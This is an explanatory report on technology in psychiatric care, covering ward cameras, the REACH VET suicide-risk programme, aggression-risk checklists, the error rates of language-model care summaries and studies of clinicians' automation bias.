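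Cameras may be especially hard on patients who already believe that somebody is spying on them. Staff can usually tell such a patient truthfully that nobody is watching, but not in a room with a working camera. Jill Archibald, an expert in psychiatric care, said that cameras can intensify paranoia and that some patients shouted at the device, according to UA.News. Brenda Campbell, a barrister for other families, told the Inquiry that the harm was greatest for patients who were detained, traumatised or neurodivergent. Smith's account of Sophie's fear of cameras fits this, although it describes only one patient. The company accepts part of the criticism. Cozens told the Inquiry in 2025 that the platform "may not be suitable for everyone".

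Stop Oxevision reports that, after a complaint against EPUT, the health service ombudsman ordered the trust in March 2026 to compensate a patient known as Miss B for failings in how it had used Oxevision in her care. The trust then carried out a rapid review, which considered pausing the system altogether. The ombudsman's finding gives patients' complaints some independent support, but it doesn't show how common such failings are.

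Patients who speak to campaigners or journalists are more likely to have had a bad experience, so their accounts can't show what share of patients feel this way. Other patients may prefer a camera to a nurse opening the door every 15 minutes, or may hardly notice it. The accounts are still a good reason for staff to ask patients about the camera before switching it on and again a few days later, since a patient who agrees on a frightening first night may feel differently by the end of the week.

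Lost trust can also make it harder to recognise danger. In the Boston emergency department study, patients' own answers predicted suicide attempts better than clinicians' ratings. A patient who feels spied on may stop answering honestly, and staff would lose one of their best sources of information while gaining alerts that are usually false alarms. None of these accounts measures how often this happens, but researchers running a trial of cameras could ask patients on wards with and without them how much they tell their nurses.

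### Reaching the patient

The best figures on how often a flag leads to action come from REACH VET, the programme for American veterans. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* reports them for each stage of the follow-up at the start and end of a 22-month period.

| | March 2017 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 6,334 | 6,624 |
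| Coordinator acknowledged the flag | 87% | 98% |
| Clinician acknowledged it | 51% | 91% |
| Clinician reviewed the patient's care | 46% | 88% |
| Someone tried to contact the patient | 43% | 86% |
| Someone reached the patient | 32% | 61% |

At first, half of the flags went no further than the coordinator. The VHA nearly doubled the share of patients it reached without making the model more accurate, though by the end about four in ten flagged patients still had no successful contact. The improvement suggests that a hospital with a disappointing tool should look at its follow-up before buying a new one.

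To measure the programme's effect, the researchers compared flagged patients with two other groups: veterans who had scored just below the threshold, and veterans from 2014 and 2015 whom the model would have flagged if the programme had existed. They also included patients just below the threshold from those earlier years. Comparing patients only before and after a flag would have been misleading, because people often reach the highest scores during a crisis and many would have improved anyway.

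The table below shows how the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt changed from the six months before they reached each tier to the six months after.

| | Top 0.1% of scores | Next 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | −7 points | −3 points |
| During the programme | −10 points | −4 points |

The fall of seven points happened without any flags. The estimated effect of the programme is the extra change in the top group after allowing for the other three:

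[−10 − (−4)] − [−7 − (−3)] = −2 percentage points

The researchers' main result, adjusted for age and sex, is a fall of five points. Adjusting for these two ordinary characteristics more than doubled the estimate, which is surprising and makes the size of the effect uncertain, although both estimates show a fall. The groups had also been on slightly different trends beforehand for most outcomes, including this one. However, better recording is unlikely to explain the fall, because closer contact should lead staff to discover and record more attempts.

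The other changes were modest. Every 100 flagged patients completed about 31 more outpatient appointments over six months, and had eight fewer mental health admissions and three fewer days with an emergency visit. Among patients with no recent safety plan, about eight more in every 100 got one. These averages include flagged patients whom nobody reached, so the benefit may have been larger for those who did speak to someone.

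The programme has not been shown to affect deaths. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) extended the follow-up to two years, using a similar comparison and 266,246 observations. A hazard ratio of 1 means no difference in the rate of death, and a ratio below 1 means a lower rate with the programme. For suicide, the ratio was 1.18 at six months, 1.25 at 12 months and 0.92 at 24 months, and none of these results was statistically significant. At 24 months, the confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 1.24, so the programme could have cut suicides by almost a third or increased them by almost a quarter.

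Suicide is rare enough, even in this group, that the researchers would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year. They also suggest that the programme may work less well for the people most likely to die, who tend to be older, less physically healthy and more often male than those who survive an attempt. There is reasonable evidence that outreach reduces recorded attempts, but not yet that it saves lives. All three researchers worked for the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the programme, though reporting no effect on deaths did not serve its interests.

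### Scoring aggression to avoid restriction

Two older trials suggest that regularly scoring patients' risk of aggression can lead ward staff to restrict them less, although the usual worry is that a flag will lead to more restriction. Both trials used the Brøset Violence Checklist, on which a nurse gives one point for each of six signs: confusion, irritability, boisterousness, verbal threats, physical threats and attacks on objects. According to *Effects of Implementing the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability*, a score of 1 or 2 means moderate risk and calls for preventive measures. At 3 or more, staff should act immediately and prepare for a possible attack.

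Abderhalden and colleagues tested the Brøset checklist on Swiss wards in a randomised trial published in 2008. The review *Alternatives to the Use of Mechanical Restraints in the Management of Agitation* reports that violent incidents fell by 41% and coercive measures by 27% on the wards that used it. These figures seem to cover only the change on those wards, so the difference from the comparison wards may have been larger or smaller. In 2011 van de Sande and colleagues reported a Dutch trial in which nurses assessed patients daily with the checklist and other scales. Wards that did this had fewer violent incidents than the comparison wards.

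*The Use of Coercive Interventions in Mental Health Care in Germany*, which also covers the Netherlands, describes what are probably the same two trials, which randomised groups of patients. Both found fewer aggressive incidents, and one found that patients spent less time in seclusion. Despite this, only a few Dutch hospitals had adopted the method.

The checklist may have reduced coercion by prompting staff to act earlier. A nurse who marks a patient as irritable at breakfast can find out what is wrong, offer a quieter room or bring forward a conversation about medication. If nobody does this until the patient throws a chair, restraint may look like the only safe choice. A low score could also reassure a nervous nurse that a loud patient isn't dangerous. Scoring also makes nurses look carefully at every patient every day, including the quiet ones, which could explain some of the benefit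 even if the scores were useless.

A later Dutch study, *Monitoring risk assessment on an acute psychiatric ward* (Florisse and Delespaul, 2020), did not reproduce the Swiss result. It compared the 26 weeks before an acute ward introduced risk assessment with the 26 weeks afterwards. Aggression and coercive interventions did not improve, and time in seclusion rose by more than ten hours on average. Nurses felt more stressed and spent more time on administration. The study covered only one ward, so a few very ill patients could explain the longer seclusion. But it shows that scoring can add paperwork without reducing aggression or coercion, so a ward can't count on the Swiss result.

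Computed scores may not have the same benefits as the checklist. Software can calculate a score without anyone looking at the patient, and looking at the patient may have been the part of the process that helped most. The checklist also records specific behaviour, such as irritability or threats, that a nurse can talk to the patient about. A 10% chance of restraint in the next three days gives the nurse little idea of what to say. The studies of the Danish restraint model and the Toronto aggression model measured how well the models identified patients in existing records, so they can't show whether staff would use less restraint after seeing the scores.

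Researchers have begun to test computed suicide scores more rigorously in outpatient care. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial to evaluate implementation* describes a trial in three American health systems. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts with usual care and switches to the new method in random order. In usual care at these clinics, clinicians can stop looking for suicide risk when a patient skips the questionnaire or denies suicidal thoughts. A risk model could prompt them to ask further questions. A similar trial on wards would randomise when each ward began to receive aggression scores. It should count restraint, seclusion and forced medication as well as assaults, because a ward could reduce violence by restricting more patients.

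### What ends up in the record

The last step is to record who responded, what they found and what they did. It is easy to neglect because it no longer seems urgent, but a hospital can't judge its flags without these records. EPUT's system recorded when someone reset Morgan-Rose's alert, but the trust couldn't find out who. Requiring a personal login for each reset would help, provided staff stopped sharing passes and had enough tablets.

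Camera data can also expose false records. EPUT's investigation into Elise's death missed the falsified observation log, even though investigators could have compared it with the times on the Oxevision images. Oxevision can flag when a second person enters a room, so a trust could pick random nights and compare these flags with the checks that nurses recorded. This would show how often visits happen on wards where nobody has died. It wouldn't show whether the nurse spoke to the patient, and it could miss brief checks from the doorway. Staff might also resent it, especially if managers punished individuals for missing checks when they had more to do than anyone could complete.

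False entries in the observation log carry over into records compiled from it. At 18:20 on the day of the incident, Elise's log recorded her as being in the communal area when she was alone in her bedroom. Software that compiled a care summary from that log would have no way to detect the error.

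## How is a care summary generated, and what errors does it contain?

Language models repeat false entries in a record, such as those in Elise Sebastian's observation log, and also make errors of their own. Researchers find the models' own errors by comparing a summary with the notes it is based on. An invention, usually called a hallucination, is a statement with no basis in the notes, while an inaccuracy contradicts them. An omission leaves out something the reader needed, and an attribution error assigns words, actions or events to the wrong person or date.

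### From several hundred pages to one

The software first selects the notes to summarise. A hospital might limit it to the last two years, or to notes by doctors, and whatever this leaves out can't appear in the summary. *AgenticSum* (2026) describes a system that also filters the text sentence by sentence before a language model drafts the summary. Filtering removes a lot of repetition, but it could easily also remove the one line about a suicide attempt in a long note about sleep.

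Next, the selected text has to fit into the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can process at once. This is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), a University of Wisconsin study, used three models with windows of 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. It cites research in which one in five patients arrived at hospital with a record about as long as *Moby-Dick*, or 206,000 words. That is roughly 350,000 tokens, nearly three times the largest of those windows. Some newer models accept a million tokens or more, so a whole record will often fit. With a smaller window, the software has to drop some notes, or summarise the record in pieces and then summarise the summaries, and that second round can lose or distort more information.

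Even when the text fits, the model may not use all of it. In the Wisconsin study, doctors rated summaries as less thorough when the notes were longer, although a typical set of notes came to only about 3,000 words. Two of the models had small context windows, which may explain part of the decline, and the researchers had told the models to make mistakes in some summaries. But Maya's record is many times longer than a typical set in that study, so her ward has reason to be concerned that a summary of it may leave things out.

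The software then sends the notes to the model with instructions for what to write, called a prompt. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, by Williams, Bains and colleagues, tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. The researchers instructed each model to write as an emergency doctor and to add nothing that was not in the note, but 42% of GPT-4's summaries still contained invented information.

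Telling a model not to invent details can't rule out inventions, because the model writes one token at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the notes and of its own text so far. A likely phrase often comes from the notes, but it can also come from similar documents in the training data. GPT-4's most common invention was filling in words that the hospital had removed from the notes to protect patients' privacy, which it did 15 times. In another 11 cases, it added details of specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged.

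This step also introduces inaccuracies and omissions. One GPT-4 summary gave a negative examination result as positive. Another listed tests and advice from psychiatry as the final plan, but that was the plan at an earlier handover between doctors. The final plan was that the patient was safe for discharge. A third summary left out a concern about a possible overdose.

Newer systems add a checking stage. *AgenticSum* checks the draft against the source text and rewrites poorly supported passages. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) presents MedAgentBrief, a system developed at Stanford. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, it drafts a summary from the patient's admission history and latest note, revises it using the other notes in date order, cross-checks it and adds citations.

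Citations let a reader trace a statement to its source, which makes inventions and inaccuracies easier to catch. They help much less with omissions, because a missing fact has no citation to follow. A citation also can't show that the cited note was correct or is still true.

Finally, a clinician reviews the summary, corrects it and decides whether to use it. Clinicians miss some errors, and omissions are especially hard to find because the clinician has to reread the notes that the summary was meant to replace. A doctor signs a discharge summary, but a summary generated for a morning handover may reach the nurses before anybody has checked it.

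### What psychiatric studies have found

*Large language models can support generation of standardized discharge summaries* comes closest to testing the kind of summary that Maya's ward uses. It compared two versions of 20 summaries of stays in a psychiatric hospital, one written by residents (doctors training as specialists) and the other by ChatGPT-4 from the residents' notes. Eight psychiatry specialists rated both versions without knowing which was which.

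| | Residents | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 5 | 3.78 | 3.12 |
| Raters expected little correction | 67% | 22% |
| Raters expected a lot of correction | 14% | 45% |
| Summaries with minor content mistakes | 10% | 30% |

ChatGPT-4 invented information in eight of 20 summaries, and raters judged 37.5% of the inventions highly relevant to care. With so few summaries, the true share containing an invention could be from about 22% to 61%. The summaries were adequately concise, but picking out the key information, which a nurse starting a shift needs, was one of the software's weakest points.

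The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to the software. The raters correctly identified 81% of its summaries as machine-written, so a dislike of such text could have lowered its scores. The residents may also have treated the patients and remembered things that nobody had written down, although a ward that relies on software for its summaries loses that knowledge too.

*Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues, 2026) examined a different task, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote 63 notes from German outpatient clinics in plain, sympathetic language for patients. The rewritten notes averaged only about 120 words, but three psychiatrists found 134 errors in a random sample of 20, or 6.7 per note.

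About half of the errors were additions. In one phone call, a patient apologised for forgetting an appointment and mentioned that their family doctor was going on holiday. The model turned the bare record of this call into an account of regret, compassion and possible disruption to care. Similar speculation appeared in 19 of the 20 notes. Other errors were less frequent but more dangerous. The model misread "n3", a German code for the size of a medicine package, as three times a day, and changed psychotherapy to physical therapy.

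The count is rough because the psychiatrists often disagreed about what was an error. Their agreement score was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, just below the usual minimum of 0.67. They found no omissions, probably because the model was instructed to preserve all the content. A summary can't preserve everything, so the study doesn't measure how often a summary would leave something out. The model was also instructed to use empathetic language, which encouraged some of the emotional additions.

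*Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* (2026) compared notes that 35 psychiatrists, 24 internists (doctors of general adult medicine) and four models wrote about two invented cases, one of depression and one of schizophrenia. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and two smaller models that a hospital can run on its own computers. Their notes were longer, more repetitive and more alike than the doctors' notes. Psychiatrists named particular symptoms and medicines, while the models often used general words such as "family", "mental" and "evaluation".

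The study measured style rather than accuracy, and each model wrote only a few notes. But style can affect what a reader notices. If every patient's summary has the same structure and tone, a nurse reading 20 of them at the start of a shift may miss what is unusual about one. Psychiatrists also used a wider range of terms for low mood than the models did. Some of these terms describe a symptom and others a diagnosis, so a model that standardises the wording could record a symptom as a diagnosis.

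In these three studies, researchers checked only ChatGPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for errors, and both models are now old. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, which is much newer, only for style. The studies therefore can't show how often a current model would make mistakes in a psychiatric summary. It might make far fewer than the older ones, but a hospital would have to test that on psychiatric notes.

### Why psychiatric notes are difficult

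Psychiatric notes consist largely of what patients said, what other people said about them and how staff interpreted it. These entries depend more on context than a blood test result, which means much the same in anyone's notes. The table gives invented lines from Maya's record and errors that a model could make when summarising them.

| Difficulty | In the notes | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Negated statement | Denied self-harm at first, later showed nurse an injury | Denies self-harm |
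| Reported speech | Sister frightened of being alone with her at home | Maya is frightened of being alone at home |
| Old incident without a date | Has hit a member of staff (copied into six admission notes) | Has repeatedly hit staff |
| Judgement written as fact | Manipulative about leave | Has a manipulative personality |

Rewriting can change the meaning of a negated statement even when it keeps the "no". One of the German notes recorded "No suicidality", which is a psychiatrist's conclusion about the patient's thoughts, intentions and behaviour. In the rewritten version, the patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts". That covers only what the patient mentioned, so it would also be true of somebody who was hiding a plan. If Maya's psychiatrist read the second version as a full assessment, she could grant leave when nobody had asked Maya about suicidal thoughts.

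Reported speech leads to attribution errors because staff write in fragments and leave out names. In another of the German notes, the patient had trouble setting boundaries with her mother, who visited every day. GPT-3.5 Turbo attributed this trouble to the patient's father. Eight of the 20 notes in the sample contained an error of this type. When a summary starts from a recording, the error can occur earlier, during transcription. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) counted speech assigned to the wrong speaker as a separate kind of error, and there are many chances for it in a ward meeting of six people.

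Summaries can misdate events because each new admission note tends to repeat the patient's history. Suppose a doctor correctly wrote "Took an overdose last month" in 2019. If another doctor copies the sentence in 2026, the software may date the overdose to 2026, and staff may put the patient under closer observation for something that happened seven years ago. Recording a recent attempt as history is a worse mistake. If the notes give no date, an accurate summary has to leave the date open.

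Judgements are the hardest to handle because a model can repeat them without making an error. A published example of a MedAgentBrief summary, *Supplementary Data 1*, describes a general hospital patient as "intermittently compliant with therapy" in its first sentence. The phrase may be fair, but a reader can't tell whether the man refused treatment, forgot it or couldn't afford it. "Manipulative" would do more damage in Maya's summary because it gives staff a reason to discount what she tells them. Deleting the word isn't always right, because the incident behind it may matter. A better summary would describe what she did, with the date and the name of whoever recorded it.

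### Error rates in general hospitals

Stanford's MedAgentBrief has had one of the more realistic tests. For ten weeks, it used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write summaries every night for patients on one inpatient unit. It produced 1,274 summaries and covered 384 discharges. The unit's 11 doctors were free to ignore the summaries, and incorporated them into the final discharge documents in 57% of cases.

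The doctors gave safety feedback on 100 of the summaries. They reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented information in 2%, and judged that 88% had no potential for harm. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two investigators who reviewed it concluded that it posed no risk. The omissions mostly concerned plans for stable long-term conditions, doubts about the diagnosis and details that deserved more emphasis. Leaving out doubts about the diagnosis could matter more on a psychiatric ward, where staff may still be working out weeks after admission whether a patient has psychosis or a reaction to trauma.

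San Francisco's emergency department results are useful as history.

| Model and setting | Summaries with an invention | With an omission | With an inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, emergency department | 64% | 50% | 36% |
| GPT-4, emergency department | 42% | 47% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Stanford inpatient unit | 2% | 25% | 20% |

The first two rows show real progress between models, since both models summarised the same 100 visits and the same team checked the summaries. The third row comes from a different hospital with different checks, so the fall in inventions from 42% to 2% can't all be due to a better model.

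These rates are hard to judge without knowing how often doctors make mistakes. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 doctors reviewed summaries of 100 stays at another San Francisco hospital service without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them. They found an average of 2.91 errors in the model's summaries and 1.82 in the doctor-written ones. They rated the two about equal in quality, but found the model's summaries more concise and less complete. On a harm scale from 0 to 7, both average scores were low, but the model's was more than twice as high, at 0.84 compared with 0.36.

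*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* found a smaller gap with simulated primary care records. Reviewers noticed 11 mistakes in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. In one summary, the AI attributed a higher dose of medicine to worsening diabetes, when the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one. A similar error in Maya's summary could present an extra check she had requested as a response to danger.

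Several of these results suggest that omissions are now a bigger problem than invented information. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* analysed 147 sets of comments from ten doctors who used a summary tool built into their record system. The comments were mostly positive, but when the doctors reported a problem with accuracy, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information. Omissions are a concern in psychiatry because the most important fact in a record may be a single sentence from years ago.

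### Why studies report such different rates

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites rates of invented content from 1.47% to 61.6%. Much of this range comes from whether researchers count the share of sentences, words or whole summaries that are affected. The share of summaries is usually the highest, because a summary counts as affected if even one sentence is invented.

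In CREOLA, a framework for judging how dangerous a model's errors are, clinicians label each sentence a model writes, recording the type of any error and whether it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* gives the main results, from 12,999 sentences and 18 combinations of model and settings. The invention rate was 1.47% and the omission rate was 3.45%. Of the inventions, 44% were significant.

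An invention rate of 1.47% sounds tiny, but a summary has many sentences. If r is the rate per sentence and n the number of sentences, and errors occur independently, then

chance of at least one invention = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

By this calculation, 26% of 20-sentence summaries would contain at least one invention, and 12% would contain a significant one. The real figures would be lower if inventions tend to cluster in the same summaries.

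*Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* reports both the share of text that was invented and the share of documents containing any invented text. When the model worked from accurate transcripts, these were 2.35% and 8.56%. When it worked from the output of a speech recogniser without special training, they rose to 8.98% and 20%. Someone could therefore accurately quote a rate of 2.35% or 20%, depending on the measure and the transcripts.

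Researchers also disagree about what counts as an error. Much of what GPT-4 made up in the emergency department summaries was standard advice about when to come back, which was often suitable but wasn't in the notes. When this advice and the filled-in privacy gaps were not counted as errors, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%. Omissions are even more a matter of opinion. A one-page summary of Maya's record has to leave out more than 99% of it, so a reviewer counts an omission only if the missing fact seems important. At Stanford, omissions even included facts that were in the summary but lacked emphasis.

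Reviewers' working conditions also affect which errors they find. In the emergency department study, two doctors independently reviewed ten parts of each visit, such as allergies and test results. The Stanford doctors gave feedback while running a ward, so they may have overlooked errors that a slower comparison would have revealed. But they knew their patients and could spot mistakes that someone with only the notes would miss.

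The Wisconsin team's method, known as PDSQI-9, rates a summary as a whole instead of counting errors. Doctors score it on nine qualities:

- whether it is accurate, thorough and useful
- whether it is organised, comprehensible and succinct
- whether it cites its sources, draws the information together and avoids stigmatising language

Most of the scores run from 1 to 5. Seven doctors made 779 ratings and agreed closely, partly because the researchers had included some deliberately bad summaries, which are easy to tell from good ones. The method captures qualities that an error count leaves out, such as stigmatising language, which is especially relevant to psychiatry. But a summary could omit a suicide attempt and still be clear, concise and well organised, and a good average score would hide the omission. The researchers also set out to exclude psychiatry notes, so a hospital can't assume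 that the scores work equally well for psychiatry notes.

The most useful figure for a psychiatric ward would be the share of its own summaries that contain a serious error, broken down by type of error. Someone would have to read the full notes to measure this. Doctors in the Wisconsin study took about ten minutes to evaluate each summary of a few thousand words of notes, so checking even one summary of a record like Maya's could take hours.

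### Summaries that play down women's needs

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested four models on descriptions of 617 older people who received care from a London council. Rickman made a male and a female version of each description, identical except for gender, and had the models summarise both. Any consistent difference between the male and female summaries must therefore come from the models.

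Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference. Google's Gemma used about 5% more words for physical health problems when the person was a man, and 8% more for mental health. These average differences are modest, but some pairs of summaries differed strikingly. One pair described the man as having a "complex medical history" and the woman as living in a town house. In another, the man was receiving care under the Mental Health Act, while a specialist nurse managed the woman's care needs. A nurse reading the woman's summary would not learn that she had been treated under mental health law.

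The models hardly ever invented diagnoses. Rickman found only 18 invented medical terms in nearly 1.6 million checks, so the difference came mainly from what Gemma left out or described vaguely. A hospital couldn't detect this by checking one summary for false statements and would have to repeat Rickman's test. It could use the same method to look for differences by race or by whether the police brought the patient in, but those comparisons would be harder to construct because race and police contact can affect many other details in a record.

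The results don't apply directly to current software on psychiatric wards. Rickman used small versions of Llama 3 and Gemma, both from 2024, and none of the descriptions was longer than 500 words. He also cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia, so a model can pass a fairness test on one kind of text and fail on another. Rickman did not measure whether care workers would give women less help after reading Gemma's summaries, though he considers it a real danger because services allocate care according to need.

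### When a recording becomes the record

Some systems create the notes as well as summarising them. They record a conversation, transcribe it and write an account that becomes part of the record. Roth and Ayers (2026), in *Your AI scribe is doing three things at once*, point out that such tools in psychiatry combine at least three distinct functions. A hospital should test each function separately, because even an accurate summary of a faulty transcript will contain the transcript's errors.

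Social workers in Britain already use such tools widely. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, studied their use in 17 local authorities. Its associate director writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) that the social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic, and many said the tools gave them more time for the people in their care. The social workers had also caught serious mistakes, including gibberish in place of names and false reports of suicidal thoughts.

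The study was too small to show how often this happens, but it suggests that checking is uneven, because some social workers spent a few minutes on it and others spent hours. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the Institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". Parker adds that social workers may find mild but persistent gender bias harder to spot than a plainly false statement, which fits Rickman's results.

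Accounts of the study differ on whether the false reports reached official records. Parker describes errors that social workers caught, whereas CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a Christian policy charity, reports that false warnings of suicidal ideation entered official records. A social worker who catches such an error can delete it, but if it stays in the record, later summaries may repeat it with a citation.

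## How does relying on a summary change a clinician's decision?

A mistake in a care summary harms a patient only if a clinician acts on it. Hospitals expect clinicians to catch mistakes by checking the summary against the notes, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes them less likely to do so. Researchers have studied automation bias mostly in general medicine, and mostly with advice about diagnosis or treatment rather than summaries.

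### Lighter editing and more errors

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few tests of clinicians working with a summary. The researchers collected two summaries of each of 100 general medical admissions at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York. The patient's own doctors had written one, and a tool built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated the other from the notes. Ten residents spent ten minutes with each patient's record and then had three minutes to improve each summary. The researchers did not tell them which summary the tool had generated.

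The residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% in the doctors' drafts. Eight attending physicians (senior doctors) then compared the edited versions. They found less false information in the doctors' version in 26% of 200 comparisons, less in the AI version in 9.5%, and no difference in the rest. Most of the differences were slight, and they rated the AI versions as more complete. Many of the errors they noticed in the AI versions concerned the order of events.

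Small and colleagues interpret the lighter editing as a sign that the AI drafts were better initially, and they list automation bias as a possible reason for the extra errors. Their study can't separate these explanations, because the attending physicians rated only the edited versions. If an AI draft began with six errors and a doctor's draft with three, residents who corrected a third of the errors in each would leave four and two, even if they trusted the AI no more than the doctor. The amount of editing doesn't show which explanation is right either, because rewording a clumsy paragraph changes hundreds of characters but correcting the year of an overdose changes only one or two.

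The researchers did not assess whether any of the errors could have harmed a patient, and they acknowledge that the three-minute limit may have been too strict and led residents to miss more. But three minutes would be generous on a psychiatric ward, where a half-hour handover for 20 patients allows 90 seconds each and nobody spends ten minutes with the record first. Time pressure matters because people check automated advice less when they have a lot else to think about, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey described in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

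In *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review), Small warns that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. After the pilot, the hospital linked every fact in a summary to its source note. It also planned a randomised trial that would turn the tool on for some clinicians and not others, and measure the quality of their notes and the time spent on them.

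### A recommendation or a flag

Some summaries also contain advice, such as a suggestion to watch a patient more closely. An experiment on mental health emergencies suggests that the wording of advice affects how readily clinicians follow it. For *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in distress, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

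The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random, so one participant might read about a white man and another might read the same story about an African-American man. One group had no AI advice. The others saw advice from a language model that was either unbiased or deliberately trained to suggest the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some saw this advice as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). Others saw only a flag saying that the model had marked the call for risk of violence. The flag appeared in exactly the cases where the recommendation would have been to call the police.

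Each figure in the table is the clinicians' odds of calling the police for one group of men divided by their odds for the other. A figure of 1 means they were equally likely to call the police for both groups.

| Advice from the AI | African-American compared with white men | Muslim men compared with men whose religion was not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 |
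| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 |

Only the odds ratios for the biased recommendation differ significantly from 1. An odds ratio of 1.54 means that if clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, they would do so for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation. The ratios for people without clinical training were similar, at 1.55 and 1.72, so training gave little protection.

When the unbiased model flagged a call, clinicians' odds of calling the police rose by 57%, but a flag from the biased model had no clear effect. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model proposed calling the police so often that clinicians began to discount it. Flags may have been easier to discount because they left the decision to the clinicians.

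The advantage of flags is less certain than the table suggests. Only 79 clinicians saw the biased flags, and the confidence interval for African-American men runs from 0.76 to 1.65, so a flag could have nearly the same effect as a recommendation. The lack of bias among clinicians without advice is also uncertain, because the summaries explicitly stated the man's race, which may have made participants more cautious.

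Still, a ward risks little by asking for summaries that report events without giving advice. "Bathroom alert at 21:40" leaves staff freer to decide for themselves than "consider closer observation" does. But participants in this experiment could check each flag against a description of the call on the same screen. A nurse who reads only a care summary cannot make that check, so a misleading description could influence her as much as a recommendation would.

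### Explanations did not rescue clinicians

Two older experiments gave little support to developers' earlier hope that clinicians would spot bad advice if the software explained its reasons. In the first, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had already scored each drug from 0 (a poor choice) to 1 (the best).

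Without advice, the clinicians' choices scored 0.36 on average. A correct recommendation raised this to 0.38, a difference that could be due to chance, while a wrong one lowered it to 0.30. The clinicians would have scored 0.67 by accepting every recommendation, so they missed most of the benefit of the good advice. They were about equally confident in all three conditions.

Some recommendations came with a list of four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly led to the choice. With this explanation, the average score after a wrong recommendation was 0.26, the lowest in the experiment. The facts probably made the wrong drug seem tailored to the patient. Clinicians who knew more about machine learning followed the recommendations much less often but chose slightly worse drugs overall.

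Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested AI explanations in the form of pictures. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to work out why patients were struggling to breathe. The clinicians were 73.0% accurate alone, and an ordinary AI model improved this by 2.9 percentage points. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

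The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of a chest X-ray the model had relied on. One biased model tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a heat map that highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. Some clinicians still accepted the diagnosis. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a later experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

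### Wrong advice from language models

Language models write fluently, which may make their mistakes more persuasive than those in a bare prediction. In the summer of 2025, the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

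Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three cases with flawed advice, their scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Twenty hours of training was not enough to protect them. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

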